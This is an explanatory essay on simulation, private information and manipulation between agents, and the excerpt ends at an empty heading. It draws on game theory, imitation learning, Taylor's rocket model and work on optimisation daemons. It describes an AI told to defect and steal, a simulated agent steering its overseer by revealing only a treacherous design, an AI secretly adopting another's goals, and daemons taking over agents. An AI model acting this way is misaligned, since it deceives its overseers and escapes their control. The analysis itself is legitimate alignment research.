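# Whether simulating another agent's reasoning reveals its private information

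## What simulating an agent gives you, and what can stay private

Suppose a computer program plays poker against an opponent who has a complete copy of its code. The opponent can run the copy on any hand and see, for example, that it raises with a pair of aces and folds with a seven and a two. The copy contains all of the program's reasoning, but running it doesn't reveal which cards the real program holds at the table.

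The same gap appears wherever one agent models another. Game theorists study players who can read each other's source code. Cryptographers study what someone can learn from a machine that holds a secret. AI safety researchers ask whether the person or system overseeing an AI can find out everything the AI knows. Jessica Taylor, who worked on AI alignment theory, put the question more generally in a 2017 post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (a daemon here is a part of a larger computation that pursues its own aims). If one agent runs another's reasoning, can the second still know something that the first does not, and can it use that to get its way?

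The modeller is the agent that runs, predicts or inspects another agent, called the modelled agent. Simulating an agent means running its reasoning step by step, rather than guessing its output from its past behaviour.

### Inputs, random bits and long computations

An agent can keep its inputs, its random bits and the results of its long computations private even from someone who has its code. The cards are inputs. Random bits matter if the program bluffs one time in ten and uses a hardware noise source to decide when. The opponent can then learn the rate of bluffing from the code, but not whether this particular raise is a bluff. If the program instead calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value, anyone who has that value can calculate them too. The program might also have spent a month of computer time on a table of the best bets for every late position in the game. The opponent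 could get the same table by running the same code, without observing anything further, but not before the next bet is due.

The cards and the noise are empirical facts, which an agent learns by observing the world. The table is a logical fact that follows from definitions, so an agent can find it by computation alone, just as it can factor a large number. Private information is any empirical or logical fact that one agent has and another lacks.

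*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates this distinction with an imaginary video-game player called Alexei. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what any sequence of button presses would do. He is logically omniscient, meaning that he already knows every consequence of what he knows and spends no time computing.

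The textbook Bayesian agent is also logically omniscient. It assigns a probability to every way the world might be and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. To revise them correctly, it must know how likely each hypothesis makes each observation, which requires having worked out what the hypothesis implies. If two such agents play cards, neither can have a private logical fact, because both already know all of them. Their knowledge can differ only about the cards and the noise. Simulation would also be pointless for them, because what a known program does with a known input is itself a logical fact, which they would know without running a copy of the program.

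Real agents are not logically omniscient, and faster hardware would not make them so. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable assignment of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. Someone who has worked out more of the consequences can offer an agent a set of bets that it accepts as fair but that together are certain to lose it money, so a private logical fact can be worth as much as a hidden ace. Current language models are plainly not omniscient in this sense, since they can benefit from reminders that would not help an omniscient agent. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that plan in a simulated household by imagining the outcomes of their actions, and reports that much of the benefit comes from restating, at the moment of choice, what the agent already knows.

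### What a modeller can get from what it holds

A modeller with only an agent's program knows which output each input would produce. If it also sees an output, it can sometimes infer the input, and a small game from Demski and Garrabrant shows when. Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² dollars if it is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best by stating what he believes. He is good at reasoning about Alice, but he is in the next room, so he can't watch her for clues about the card.

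Suppose Alice shows a Low card and hides a High one. With a Low card she loses nothing. With a High card, her refusal to show it reveals what it is, so Bob says p = 1 and she loses a dollar. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows the card, Bob can do no better than p = 1/2, and she loses 25 cents whichever card she has. Bob understands Alice's rule equally well in both cases, but the second rule keeps the card private because it has her do the same thing with either card.

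A modeller with the program, the inputs and a record of any random bits can reproduce every step, though it gets all this information in raw form. With only past behaviour, it can fit a statistical pattern to what the agent has done, but the pattern may fail in situations unlike those on record. Two programs that have played a thousand hands identically can differ on the next one. People who test AI systems distinguish black-box access, which covers only a system's inputs and outputs, from white-box access, which includes its internal state. A black-box tester has an advantage over someone with only a record of past play, because the tester can choose the inputs.

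You can have every step of a computation and still not understand what the steps imply. The trace of a neural network is a very long list of multiplications and additions, none of which is labelled "the opponent is bluffing". In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had to cross a small grid, pick up a key and open a door. The prompt gave the model the whole grid, including its own position. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact off the network's internal numbers, to recover that position. On states absent from their training, the probes recovered the exact position in 34.8% of cases from the numbers just before the model began to reason, and in 13.1% from those at the end of its reasoning. They came within one cell in 95.5% and 60.8% of cases. Better probes might do better, so these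 figures don't measure what the network contains. But although the internal numbers were complete and the prompt stated the position in plain text, the probes often recovered it only approximately.

### Paying to learn what another player will do

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives one player in an ordinary two-player game an extra move. That player can give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn what the other player will do, then play the best response.

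In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI to manage them. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. If Bobble has secretly told the AI to defect, it takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects the theft and declines the offer, so neither gains anything. Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, which lets Alice pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn whether it will cooperate.

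This does not make Bobble perfectly honest. If it always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then Bobble would do better to steal. There is an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone, in which Bobble defects 7% of the time. At that rate Alice's expected loss from blind trust, 0.07 × $100,000, equals the price of a simulation. Alice simulates five times in six and trusts blindly once in six. That leaves Bobble indifferent, since a sixth of $150,000 is the $25,000 it earns by cooperating. On average Alice comes out $16,250 ahead and Bobble $25,000. If simulation cost less, Bobble would defect less often, while Alice would go on simulating at the same rate. (The old outcome, in which Alice walks out, also survives as an equilibrium.)

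Kovařík and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, simulation makes a better outcome possible for both players in every game where lack of trust is the only obstacle, provided that simulating takes few enough resources. Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In one of their examples, two people consider starting a business in which one of them would lock the profits behind a four-letter password. If the second person can simulate the first's choice of password, the second will steal the money. The first foresees this and never joins the business.

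In these games, the simulator learns what the other player will do, which is different from learning what the other player knows. The model treats even the password as a move, like rock or paper, rather than as a piece of knowledge. In poker, a perfect forecast that the program will fold doesn't reveal which of its folding hands it holds. The opponent also couldn't produce that forecast by running a copy of the program, because the copy needs the program's cards as input. The model assumes that the simulator can get the forecast for a fee and doesn't specify how.

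It also reveals the outcome of any coin the simulated player tosses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) removes that ability. Alice faces a robot that Bob has chosen to play for him, and simulating it gives her its probabilities but not its move. If the robot plays rock, paper and scissors with a chance of one third each, she learns nothing useful. If Bob instead picks at random between a robot that always plays rock, one that always plays paper and one that always plays scissors, she learns the move exactly. Bob's play looks the same over many games either way, but the simulation reveals his move only when the random choice is made beforehand.

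This change undoes the earlier result about trust. In the new version of the game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000. Cooperation earns each of them $20,000, defection gives Bob the whole $100,000, and a simulation costs Alice $2,000. Bob has no reason to send a robot that always cooperates, because Alice will still trust one that cooperates 99% or even 90% of the time after inspecting it. He can lower the rate to five times in six, where her expected gain from trusting is zero (5/6 × $20,000 = 1/6 × $100,000). She then can't earn back the $2,000, so she stops simulating, and in the only remaining equilibrium she doesn't lend.

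Alice can benefit from simulation if she has a middle option. Suppose she can also trust Bob partially, which earns each of them $10,000 if the robot cooperates and loses her only $25,000 if it defects. Bob can now lower the robot's cooperation rate only to about 88%, because below that Alice would switch to partial trust and he would earn less. This leaves some surplus to pay for the simulation, so both sides can profit if simulation costs are low. In the password example, a password that Bob's robot draws at random stays private, so the partner cannot steal and the business goes ahead. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games this weaker simulation helps both players where perfect prediction does not.

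A modeller that cannot predict an agent's random choices can still simulate the agent many times. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a family of "simulation problems" in which a simulator may test an agent several times before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell a test from the real thing. It notes that if an agent misbehaves with some fixed probability, its chance of passing falls exponentially as the number of tests grows. The tests estimate how the agent tends to behave, but they do not predict its next random choice or reveal an input that the tester never had.

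### Imitating an expert who saw more

A modeller trying to imitate an expert often has only a record of what the expert did. If the expert relied on observations that the record leaves out, the imitator goes wrong. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that list which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

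The model predicts the expert correctly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half, and when the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize there with certainty. When the model chooses for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own pick as though the expert had made it, as evidence that someone had observed the prize in that box, although nobody had. Whichever box it picked, it therefore predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half.

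If θ is the location of the prize and a is the box opened, Bayes' rule makes P(θ | a) proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ). The second factor is the evidence from an informed expert's choice, so it must be removed when the model makes the choice. Ortega and colleagues remove it by treating the model's own actions as interventions, a term from causal inference for variables that someone sets from outside, whose values therefore give no evidence about their usual causes. This leaves P(θ), which is still one half, so the forecast of a prize correctly falls to one half. An agent can then learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. The correction requires knowing what causes what, because if opening a box put the prize there, the action would determine where the prize is.

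In one of their variations, a card player sees the opponents' hands. A program that learned poker from that player's record would call enormous bets as if it had seen the cards too.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) deliberately reproduces this failure with a padlock that has 15 switches and a secret 15-bit code. Ten bits of the code are the same in every game and five change at random. The experts in the training data always know the full code. A small neural network trained on their games can learn the ten fixed bits but can only guess the other five, and it predicts that its guesses will open the lock because the experts' moves always did. The researchers measured this false confidence as the distance between the network's forecast that the lock would open and the truth. The distance was 1.3863 after training on the experts'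 games and fell to 0.1773 after further training on the network's own games, with failures labelled as such.

Practice raised the network's success rate at finding the code only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%. It corrected the network's false confidence about the last five bits but gave it almost no information about their values. Learning from experts still helped greatly, since a network trained only on random play succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Douglas and colleagues argue that neither a larger model nor more records of the same kind would remove the delusion, because it comes from information missing from the records.

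They also describe a related fault, in which the hidden information is the recorded player's skill. In a three-round card game, an opening diamond wins for certain if two more diamonds follow, and an opening heart wins half the time whatever is played next. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners opened with a heart. A model that imitates winners therefore opens with a heart two thirds of the time, as if it would play the later rounds like the average player, even though it would have followed an opening diamond with two more.

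Some of what a record omits was never the expert's private information. A pilot's log may leave out both an instrument reading the pilot used and a gust of wind the pilot didn't foresee. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the first kind privileged information and the second confounding noise, which shifts the expert's actions and creates spurious correlations. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) makes the same distinction and notes that if the noise is correlated across the whole record, an imitator cannot separate what the expert intended from the effects of the noise.

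To treat its own actions as interventions, an agent must be able to tell them apart from everyone else's, and language models have made some progress there. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared base models, trained only on general text, with models further trained to be assistants. The assistants predicted the next word with more confidence when reading their own earlier output than when reading another model's. Base models showed no such difference, and the effect was close to zero in the smallest assistants. This is a kind of self-recognition, but it doesn't show that the assistants treat their own words as interventions. A model that grows more confident on reading its own words may be discounting them as evidence, or it may be counting them as evidence, as the imitator with the boxes did.

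### Messages and manipulative force

Modelled agents also produce messages, which are outputs that the modeller acts on. A message can be a bet, a sentence, a design, a forecast, or even a refusal to show a card, if the refusal depends on the card. A message has manipulative force when it can make its receiver act for the sender's ends in a way the receiver would not if it knew what the sender knows. Suppose Bobble tells its AI to defect, then promises Alice that the AI will cooperate. Alice will hand over her savings if she believes the promise, but she would walk out if she knew about the instruction. The promise therefore has manipulative force, which a $7,000 simulation would remove.

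By this definition, a sender cannot use a message to manipulate a receiver who already knows everything the sender knows. Taylor's toy model relies on the same point, since an agent that can see the relevant logical fact for itself can ignore the message when it chooses.

Someone can manipulate an agent using only true statements. Demski and Garrabrant describe a predictor that tells an agent what the agent is about to do. If several predictions would each come true once spoken, the predictor can steer the agent by choosing which one to say. The agent has a defence, because it decides in advance how it will respond to what it hears. Reminders can be used in a similar way. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* warns that someone could write the notes an agent reads so as to steer its choices. The writer can do this by including one true fact and leaving out another.

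For any modeller and modelled agent, we need to find out what the agent knows that the modeller does not, whether the modeller can get that information and what that would take, and how the agent could use messages to inform or mislead the modeller in the meantime. The poker program has its cards and perhaps a table of best bets. Its opponent can compute the table, given time, but cannot get the cards from the code, and any raise may be a bluff until the hand ends.

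## The simulated engineer and the Neptune rocket

In the rocket story in Taylor's 2017 post, all the relevant facts are logical facts, and there is no private information. Agent A wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or simulate an alien civilisation, B, and ask B how to build one. A may well believe that B is the better rocket designer.

B has a reason to design a rocket that works. A working rocket is useful for almost any purpose, so B can guess that whoever runs the simulation wants one and will discard a design that doesn't fly. But B could also use a working design to serve its own values, for example by including robots that will pursue them after the launch. Taylor suggests that people with powerful enough computers could face the same choice, since the easiest way for them to solve hard mathematical problems might be to run an AI that doesn't share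 their aims.

Taylor credits Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, with most of these ideas, and adds a formal model to make sense of why A expects to get better rockets by thinking about how B thinks about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly. This is odd because B runs on A's computer, so all of B's thinking about rockets is part of A's own computation.

### Why A can ignore B's message if it has B's fact

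A rocket design r is a string of bits. Its success s(r) and treachery t(r) each range from 0 to 1, where treachery measures how far the rocket serves B's values over A's. A's utility is s(r) − 0.1·t(r), and B's is s(r) + 0.1·t(r). Both agents give success ten times as much weight as treachery, so they disagree only about which working rocket to build.

Each agent also learns one logical fact. A learns a string Y, and B learns a different string Z. Each string is defined by a formula, but computing the string from its formula may take a very long time. B then computes a message M, which A reads from the simulation before choosing a design.

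Suppose first that A can see Z as well. It should then build whichever design has the highest expected utility given both facts, E[s(r) − 0.1·t(r) | Y, Z]. The message doesn't appear in that formula, because B computes M from Z with a program that A has. Call the program f, so that M = f(Z). Someone who knows Z and can follow f is already certain what the message will be, and learning something of which you are already certain changes none of your expectations. So for every design r,

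E[s(r) − 0.1·t(r) | Y, Z, M] = E[s(r) − 0.1·t(r) | Y, Z].

The best design is therefore the same whatever B sends. Z screens off M, meaning that learning M changes no expectation for someone who knows Z. A would build the same rocket whether B were honest, malicious or broken. This holds even if B tosses coins to choose its message, since the coins carry no information about rockets.

Taylor adds that because A is simulating B, it should in principle be able to learn every logical fact that B knows. (Taylor likens this to informed oversight, the problem of judging an AI when you need to know what it knows.) If A can learn all these facts, B can never manipulate it.

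The derivation tacitly assumes that A can draw from Z whatever B draws from it. Suppose Z is a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, and M is one of the primes. Z determines M completely, but if A sees Z and can't factor it, A learns something new from M, and the equation above fails. The argument holds without qualification only if A is logically omniscient, and such an agent has no use for simulations. A more limited agent needs B's conclusions, in a form it can use, as well as the material that B started from.

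### The hash function example

Taylor then uses a hash function to work through a case in which A can't see Z. A hash function turns a string of any length into a string of fixed length, say 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, but changing one bit of the input gives an output that looks like a fresh series of coin tosses. With a good hash function, the fastest known way to find an input with a particular kind of output is to try one input after another.

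Here the hash function represents rocket engineering. A design r flies (s(r) = 1) if its hash starts with 100 zeros, and otherwise s(r) = 0. A design is treacherous if its own first bit is 1. A's fact Y contains no information. B's fact Z is a pair of designs that both fly, a harmless r₀ that starts with 0 and a treacherous r₁ that starts with 1.

If a design needed only 20 zeros in its hash to fly, an ordinary computer could find one that works. Each bit is a zero half the time, so a design flies with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The computer would need about a million tries to find a working design, but only one to check it.

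| What happens | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| B shows r₀ and A builds it | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B shows r₁ and A builds it | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A rejects B's design and builds an untested one that starts with a 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Taylor assumes that both agents follow causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the act with the best effects and treats whatever the act can't influence as settled. B's message is already settled when A chooses. If the message is r₁, A gets 0.9 by building it and roughly nothing by guessing, so it builds r₁. B foresees this and sends r₁, because it prefers 1.1 to 1.0. A then hashes the design once, counts the zeros and launches r₁, which is treacherous.

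B has told A nothing false. A can even see the treachery, because the design starts with a 1. B's power comes from choosing which of two true solutions to show. A does 0.9 better than if it had guessed, but it would have built r₀ if it had had Z, so the message has manipulative force.

The strength of B's position depends on what A could do without B. With 20 zeros, A can turn down r₁ and search for itself among the strings that start with a 0. That takes about a million tries, perhaps a second on a laptop, and is worth doing if the computing reduces A's utility by less than 0.1. With 100 zeros, the search takes about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) tries, which would take a machine making a trillion tries a second about 40 billion years. A can still check B's design in a single try, but it has no realistic way to find another, so it has to take what B offers.

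The result also depends on how little A minds treachery. If A's utility were s(r) − 2·t(r), a working but treacherous rocket would be worth −1 to A, worse than no rocket. A would then reject r₁ without any special resolve. Since B also wants a rocket to fly, it would do better to send r₀.

### What A can recover from running B

A does badly because B can observe Z and A can't. Taylor finds that assumption strange for an ideal agent, but it is strange for any agent that actually runs B. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) proves a related result for programs that consult an outside source of random answers. A simulator that has another agent's full description and can query the same source can reproduce that agent's behaviour with the same probabilities. It may not be able to if the agent uses private tools or memory that the simulator can't reach. So if A can run B, Z is somewhere in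 A's own machine rather than in a private store, either because A supplied it or because B worked it out there.

If the hashes must start with 20 zeros, A could recover r₀ with little extra computation by logging every string that B's engineers test and keeping the ones whose hashes qualify. B needs about two million tries to find both designs, a million among the strings that start with a 0 and a million among the rest. B would then gain nothing by staying silent about r₀. To keep r₀ out of A's log, B would have to disguise the test itself, because scrambling r₀ afterwards would be too late.

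With 100 zeros, B can't have found the pair by brute force, because the search would have run on A's hardware and taken 40 billion years. Either someone gave Z to B, or B knows a weakness in the hash function that makes the search short. Such a weakness would be a more valuable logical fact than either design, because A could use it to find as many harmless rockets as it liked. It also better matches the original story, in which a civilisation that is good at rockets has methods as well as finished plans. But A can't learn the method just from a log of the strings B tests. A would have to understand why B tests those strings, and the reasons may be spread across all of B's science.

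B can also keep its advantage by never finding r₀. If its engineers test only strings that start with a 1, they reach a treacherous design after about a million tries, and no harmless one ever appears in the simulation. A could read all of B's thoughts and still have only r₁. B then can't manipulate A through the message, because A knows everything B knows, but B still gets its way by choosing what to look for. This is consistent with the screening-off argument, which covers what B can do with a message once the facts are fixed, but not B's influence over which facts anyone has computed.

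The comments under Taylor's post discussed how much computation it would take to extract what B knows. One commenter imagined a limited agent that would need about 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem properly. The agent also has an algorithm that it only partly understands, which gets close to the right answer in about n² steps but has a small bias of unknown direction. For n = 100, that is 10,000 steps instead of about 10³⁰. The commenter thought the agent might sensibly treat such an algorithm as a hostile agent with its own knowledge of logical facts.

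A reply pointed out that the agent must have some reason to believe the fast algorithm approximates the slow one, and suggested that this reason would also let the agent learn the information the algorithm contains. The thread ended in partial agreement. The agent probably can learn those facts, but doing so might take as unreasonably long as solving the problem properly, and a design that makes every fact available at the top level may have to be slower. The last comment connected this hunch to P versus NP, the open problem of whether every question whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The hash example has the same asymmetry, since checking a design takes one try and finding one takes 2¹⁰⁰.

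Taylor hoped for an algorithm that learns from every logical fact computed anywhere in its execution, so that no part of it has information that the whole lacks. (Christiano later asked a version of this question about the smallest circuit that can do a task, in *Open question*.) Taylor thought this could fail mainly if the most efficient way to work out certain facts, such as facts about rockets, is to simulate agents with different values, and nobody can learn from those agents' thoughts except through what they choose to report. Taylor also noted that logical inductors, forecasting algorithms made up of many competing traders, already have a version of the problem, since a trader can have information before the whole algorithm does.

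### What changes if A can commit itself

Taylor assumes causal decision theory and doesn't work out the alternatives, but the table shows what would happen if A could bind itself in advance. Suppose that before running B, A commits to never building a design that starts with a 1. B then gets 1.0 if it sends r₀ and about nothing if it sends r₁, which A will reject, so it sends r₀. A gets the full 1.0, the same as if it had seen Z. The commitment removes B's influence, but B still has private information because A knows only one of its two designs.

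The rule also works if B looks only for treacherous designs. Once a treacherous design is worthless to B, B has good reason to search the strings that start with a 0, because searching them takes just as long as searching the others.

A doesn't have to reject every treacherous design to give B a reason to be honest. If A rejects a treacherous design with probability q, B expects 1.1 × (1 − q) from sending r₁ and 1.0 from sending r₀. B therefore does better by sending r₀ when q is above 1/11, or about 9%.

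The commitment has to be binding, though, and B has to know about it. If B sends r₁ anyway, the rule requires A to throw away a rocket worth 0.9 to it, and a causal decision theorist would drop the rule at that moment. B can reason about A, so it will ignore a rule that it expects A to drop. If B thinks A is an ordinary causal decision theorist, it will send r₁, and A will end up with nothing. A can try to avoid this by telling the simulated B about the rule, but B has to believe A.

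B might commit itself too. If B is built to send r₁ whatever A's policy is, A's refusal no longer changes what B sends, and A does better to accept 0.9 than to refuse and get nothing. The outcome then depends on which of the two adjusts to the other. A has some advantages, since it decides whether B runs at all and, if it has several civilisations to choose from, can pick one that responds to incentives. But A loses its advantage if it looks at B's answer before settling on a policy, because by then r₁ may be the only offer.

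A must also be able to recognise treachery. That is easy when treachery is the first bit of a string, but much harder when it is a robot that will change sides in forty years. Suppose A can inspect a design for treachery, but doing so takes a lot of resources. A can then commit to inspecting a random share of designs and rejecting the treacherous ones it finds. The arithmetic is the same as before, so inspecting slightly more than one design in eleven is enough to keep B honest, provided that an inspection always finds the treachery. If it finds treachery only half the time, A has to inspect more than two in eleven. If A cannot detect treachery, it has no rule to enforce and can only take B's design, with an expected utility of at least 0.9, or do without a rocket.

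Other messages from a simulated mind could do more damage than a slanted rocket design. Arbital's *distant SIs*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes an AI that models a superintelligence whose only aim is to make paperclips. The AI concludes that the paperclip maker will do something terrible unless the AI adopts the same aim and hides the change from its programmers. This is blackmail by an agent that exists only in the AI's model. Unlike B's offer of a rocket, which leaves A better off than no offer would, a threat leaves its target worse off whether or not the target gives in. Advance commitment applies here too, because an agent gains nothing by threatening a target that is sure to ignore the threat.

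Arbital favours designing the first AI so that it doesn't think about distant superintelligences at all, arguing that no known task for an AI with limited aims requires it to. The article also argues for caution on moral grounds, because a detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain beings who can be wronged. For A, the equivalent policy is not to run B. A would then need a million tries with 20 zeros, and would have to go without the rocket with 100.

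### Daemons that nobody asked for

A decided to run B and knows that B has its own values, whereas work on daemons is mostly about agents that nobody meant to create. According to Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a system under heavy optimisation can itself become an optimiser, with different aims from the process that shaped it. The standard example is natural selection, which optimised DNA for reproduction and produced a brain that pursues its own goals. Pursuing those goals went along with having more descendants for a long time, but no longer reliably does. An advanced AI that optimised one of its own components could produce something similar, such as a part whose goal is to maximise some quantity that used to track free memory.

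In the rocket case, A might never think of simulating aliens. It might search through millions of programs for one that outputs good designs, and the program that scores best might happen to contain a B. Demski and Garrabrant consider this a basic difficulty for any agent made of parts, since the parts can work against each other.

According to Arbital, at least one of four protections should hold wherever an AI applies optimisation. The optimisation may be too weak to produce a daemon. The system being optimised, such as a small network without loops, may be too simple to contain one. The AI may understand the danger well enough to avoid building separate reasoners, or it may build only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties. A gives up the last two protections when it runs B on purpose, and relies on a fifth, its ability to learn whatever B learns.

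Taylor soon doubted how far that protection goes. The first post appeared on 11 February 2017, and LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates a second, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, to 23 February, when Taylor was working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the second post, Taylor still thinks that an ideal agent can sometimes simply learn from its subagents' logical observations, but no longer thinks that this works in every case. A maximally efficient agent will therefore contain daemons and spend some of its resources guarding against them, as an animal spends energy on an immune system.

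Taylor pictures an agent as a tree, with the overall goal at the top and layers of subagents with smaller goals below it. A goal can go wrong at any level. Taylor thinks that defending against takeover by daemons doesn't make an agent less efficient. Daemons that take over an agent face the same danger from their own parts, so they need defences too. Unless the takeovers go on forever, the chain ends in something with defences that work. Taylor compares this with cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a single whale, but it can't then gather food, and it would need protection against cancers of its own. Any creature that lived as whales do would need the same protection, so cancer doesn't put whales at a disadvantage against such rivals. This argument is only about competition, and it doesn't show that a particular whale will survive, or that the values of an agent A will survive as A wants.

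An agent can also guard against the wrong threats. Suppose an agent cares only about an idealised mathematical version of its computer, while the real computer has a flaw called row hammer, which lets a program flip bits in memory by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. The agent will guard against subagents that go wrong through errors in its calculations, because those can happen in the idealised version, but not against a subagent that exploits row hammer. The subagent's advantage here comes from an empirical fact about hardware, which the top-level agent has no reason to look for. Taylor suggests that giving the agent a general motive to have little impact on the world, including parts its goal doesn't mention, might help.

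If the usual defences aren't enough, an agent could give up some efficiency for better ones, but Taylor points out that the overhead could accumulate at every level of the agent in a "fractal" structure. If the world spends 10% more on security so that no nation can take it over, each nation spends 10% more so that no city can take it over, and so on through individual people down to the parts of cells, the total rises by far more than 10%. An agent with ten billion parts, grouped in tens, has ten levels. If the overheads add up, the agent's total resource use doubles. If each level multiplies the resource use of the one below, the total is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times what it was. Either way, the overhead keeps growing as the agent gets larger. Taylor isn't sure how realistic this picture is, but expects its plausibility alone to hinder any formal analysis of alignment.

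Christiano replied to the post that this possibility would probably make the orthogonality thesis false, the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If defences at every level make an agent's overhead grow with the logarithm of its complexity, an agent that insists on keeping its own values bears this overhead, while one that lets its daemons take over avoids it. Christiano thinks it relatively plausible that the most successful agents would accept takeover, because each would gain as much on average from taking over others as it lost to its own daemons. A daemon that tried to cheat by taking over its parent while defending itself would fall behind under enough competition. The most efficient agents would then all pursue some compromise among the values that efficient daemons tend to have, and those values needn't resemble ours.

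Christiano thinks humans couldn't prevent this directly. They might prevent it indirectly through a trade, agreeing to build an efficient but daemon-prone agent only after confirming that the daemons' values would make this worthwhile for humans. He calls this idea radically confusing and doubts that humans will resolve it. Christiano considers this the most likely way for the orthogonality thesis to fail, but he doesn't expect it to cause an unrecoverable problem today, because a logarithm grows slowly and the constants involved are probably not that bad. But it would rule out a proof that an agent with safe goals can match any rival's efficiency no matter how large the two become.

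Another commenter doubted that a well-built mind would develop sophisticated daemons. The brain's visual system is a powerful product of optimisation, and it never seems to attempt a takeover. The commenter wrote that it would be silly to describe optical illusions as the work of daemons. The visual system is good evidence that a lot of useful computation can happen without any agent inside it. It is weaker evidence about rocket design, which takes planning and invention, and it doesn't apply if A can't design the rocket itself and knowingly runs a civilisation to get the design.

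## Two forecasters who exchange their estimates

Taylor's B chooses its message to serve its own goals. Suppose instead that two agents are honest and logically omniscient, so that each lacks only the other's observations. Each tells the other its estimate of how likely some event is, but not what it has observed.

### Aumann's theorem

Both agents start from the same prior, the probabilities they give to every possible state of the world before observing anything. They then observe different things, and each uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a new estimate, its posterior. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they must be equal.

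A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. If two people attend an event and see each other there, the event becomes common knowledge between them. *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* (Koessler, 2000) contrasts common knowledge with mutual knowledge, which requires only that everyone knows the fact, and with distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know if its members combined everything they knew.

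An agent's observations sort the possible states into cells. The agent knows which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within a cell apart. We can find what is common knowledge between two agents by starting with either agent's cell containing the true state, then repeatedly adding every cell of either agent that overlaps the states collected so far, until no new states are added. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in all the collected states.

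The proof is short. If it is common knowledge that the first agent's posterior is q₁, then it is q₁ in each of that agent's cells in the block, so the event's probability given the whole block is also q₁. The second agent's cells make up the same block, so by the same reasoning this same probability is q₂. Therefore, q₁ = q₂.

### An exchange with nine states

Aumann's theorem describes agents whose posteriors are already common knowledge. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed how agents can reach common knowledge. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) restates their result that two agents who take turns announcing their current estimates must agree after finitely many turns if the number of states is finite.

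In this example, there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Forecaster A learns only which of the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state, and forecaster B learns only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it. Both estimate the probability that the state is either 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so A knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, and B knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

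| Announcement | When the speaker would say this | States that remain possible for anyone listening |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/3 | A's cell is {1,2,3} or {4,5,6} | 1 to 6 |
| B: 1/2 | B's cell is {1,2,3,4} | 1 to 4 |
| A: 1/3 again | A's cell is {1,2,3} | 1 to 3 |
| B: 1/3 | B now knows the state is 1, 2 or 3 | 1 to 3 |

B changes its estimate only after A repeats its estimate of 1/3. If the state had been 4, A would have started with {4,5,6}. B's announcement of 1/2 would then have ruled out 5 and 6, and A would have become certain. A stays at 1/3, so B can rule out state 4.

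In state 1, before either announces an estimate, A knows that B's is 1/2, and B knows that A's is 1/3 because A would say 1/3 in either of the cells B considers possible. Their disagreement doesn't contradict the theorem, because the estimates are not yet common knowledge. B thinks the state might be 4, and in that case A wouldn't have known B's estimate until B announced it. Aumann gives a four-state example of the same kind.

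Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest treating silence as a repetition of the speaker's last opinion. If A had said nothing on its second turn, B would have learned just as much, provided B knew that A would announce any change in its estimate.

By the end, both forecasters know that the state is 1, 2 or 3, which is all they could have learned by comparing their observations directly. But to interpret A's estimates, B had to know A's cells and what A would say in each one, which meant simulating A on every input A might have had. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a post on the mathematics behind the theorem, argues that this makes the procedure unrealistic for people, since a single error in the chain of inferences ruins it. Telling each other what they had seen would be much easier.

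Someone who has the transcript but doesn't know the cells learns very little. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that any finite series of estimates could have come from two perfectly rational agents, unless one agent announces complete certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, the agents agree on 1/4 for four turns and then both move to 3/4.

### Agreement without disclosure

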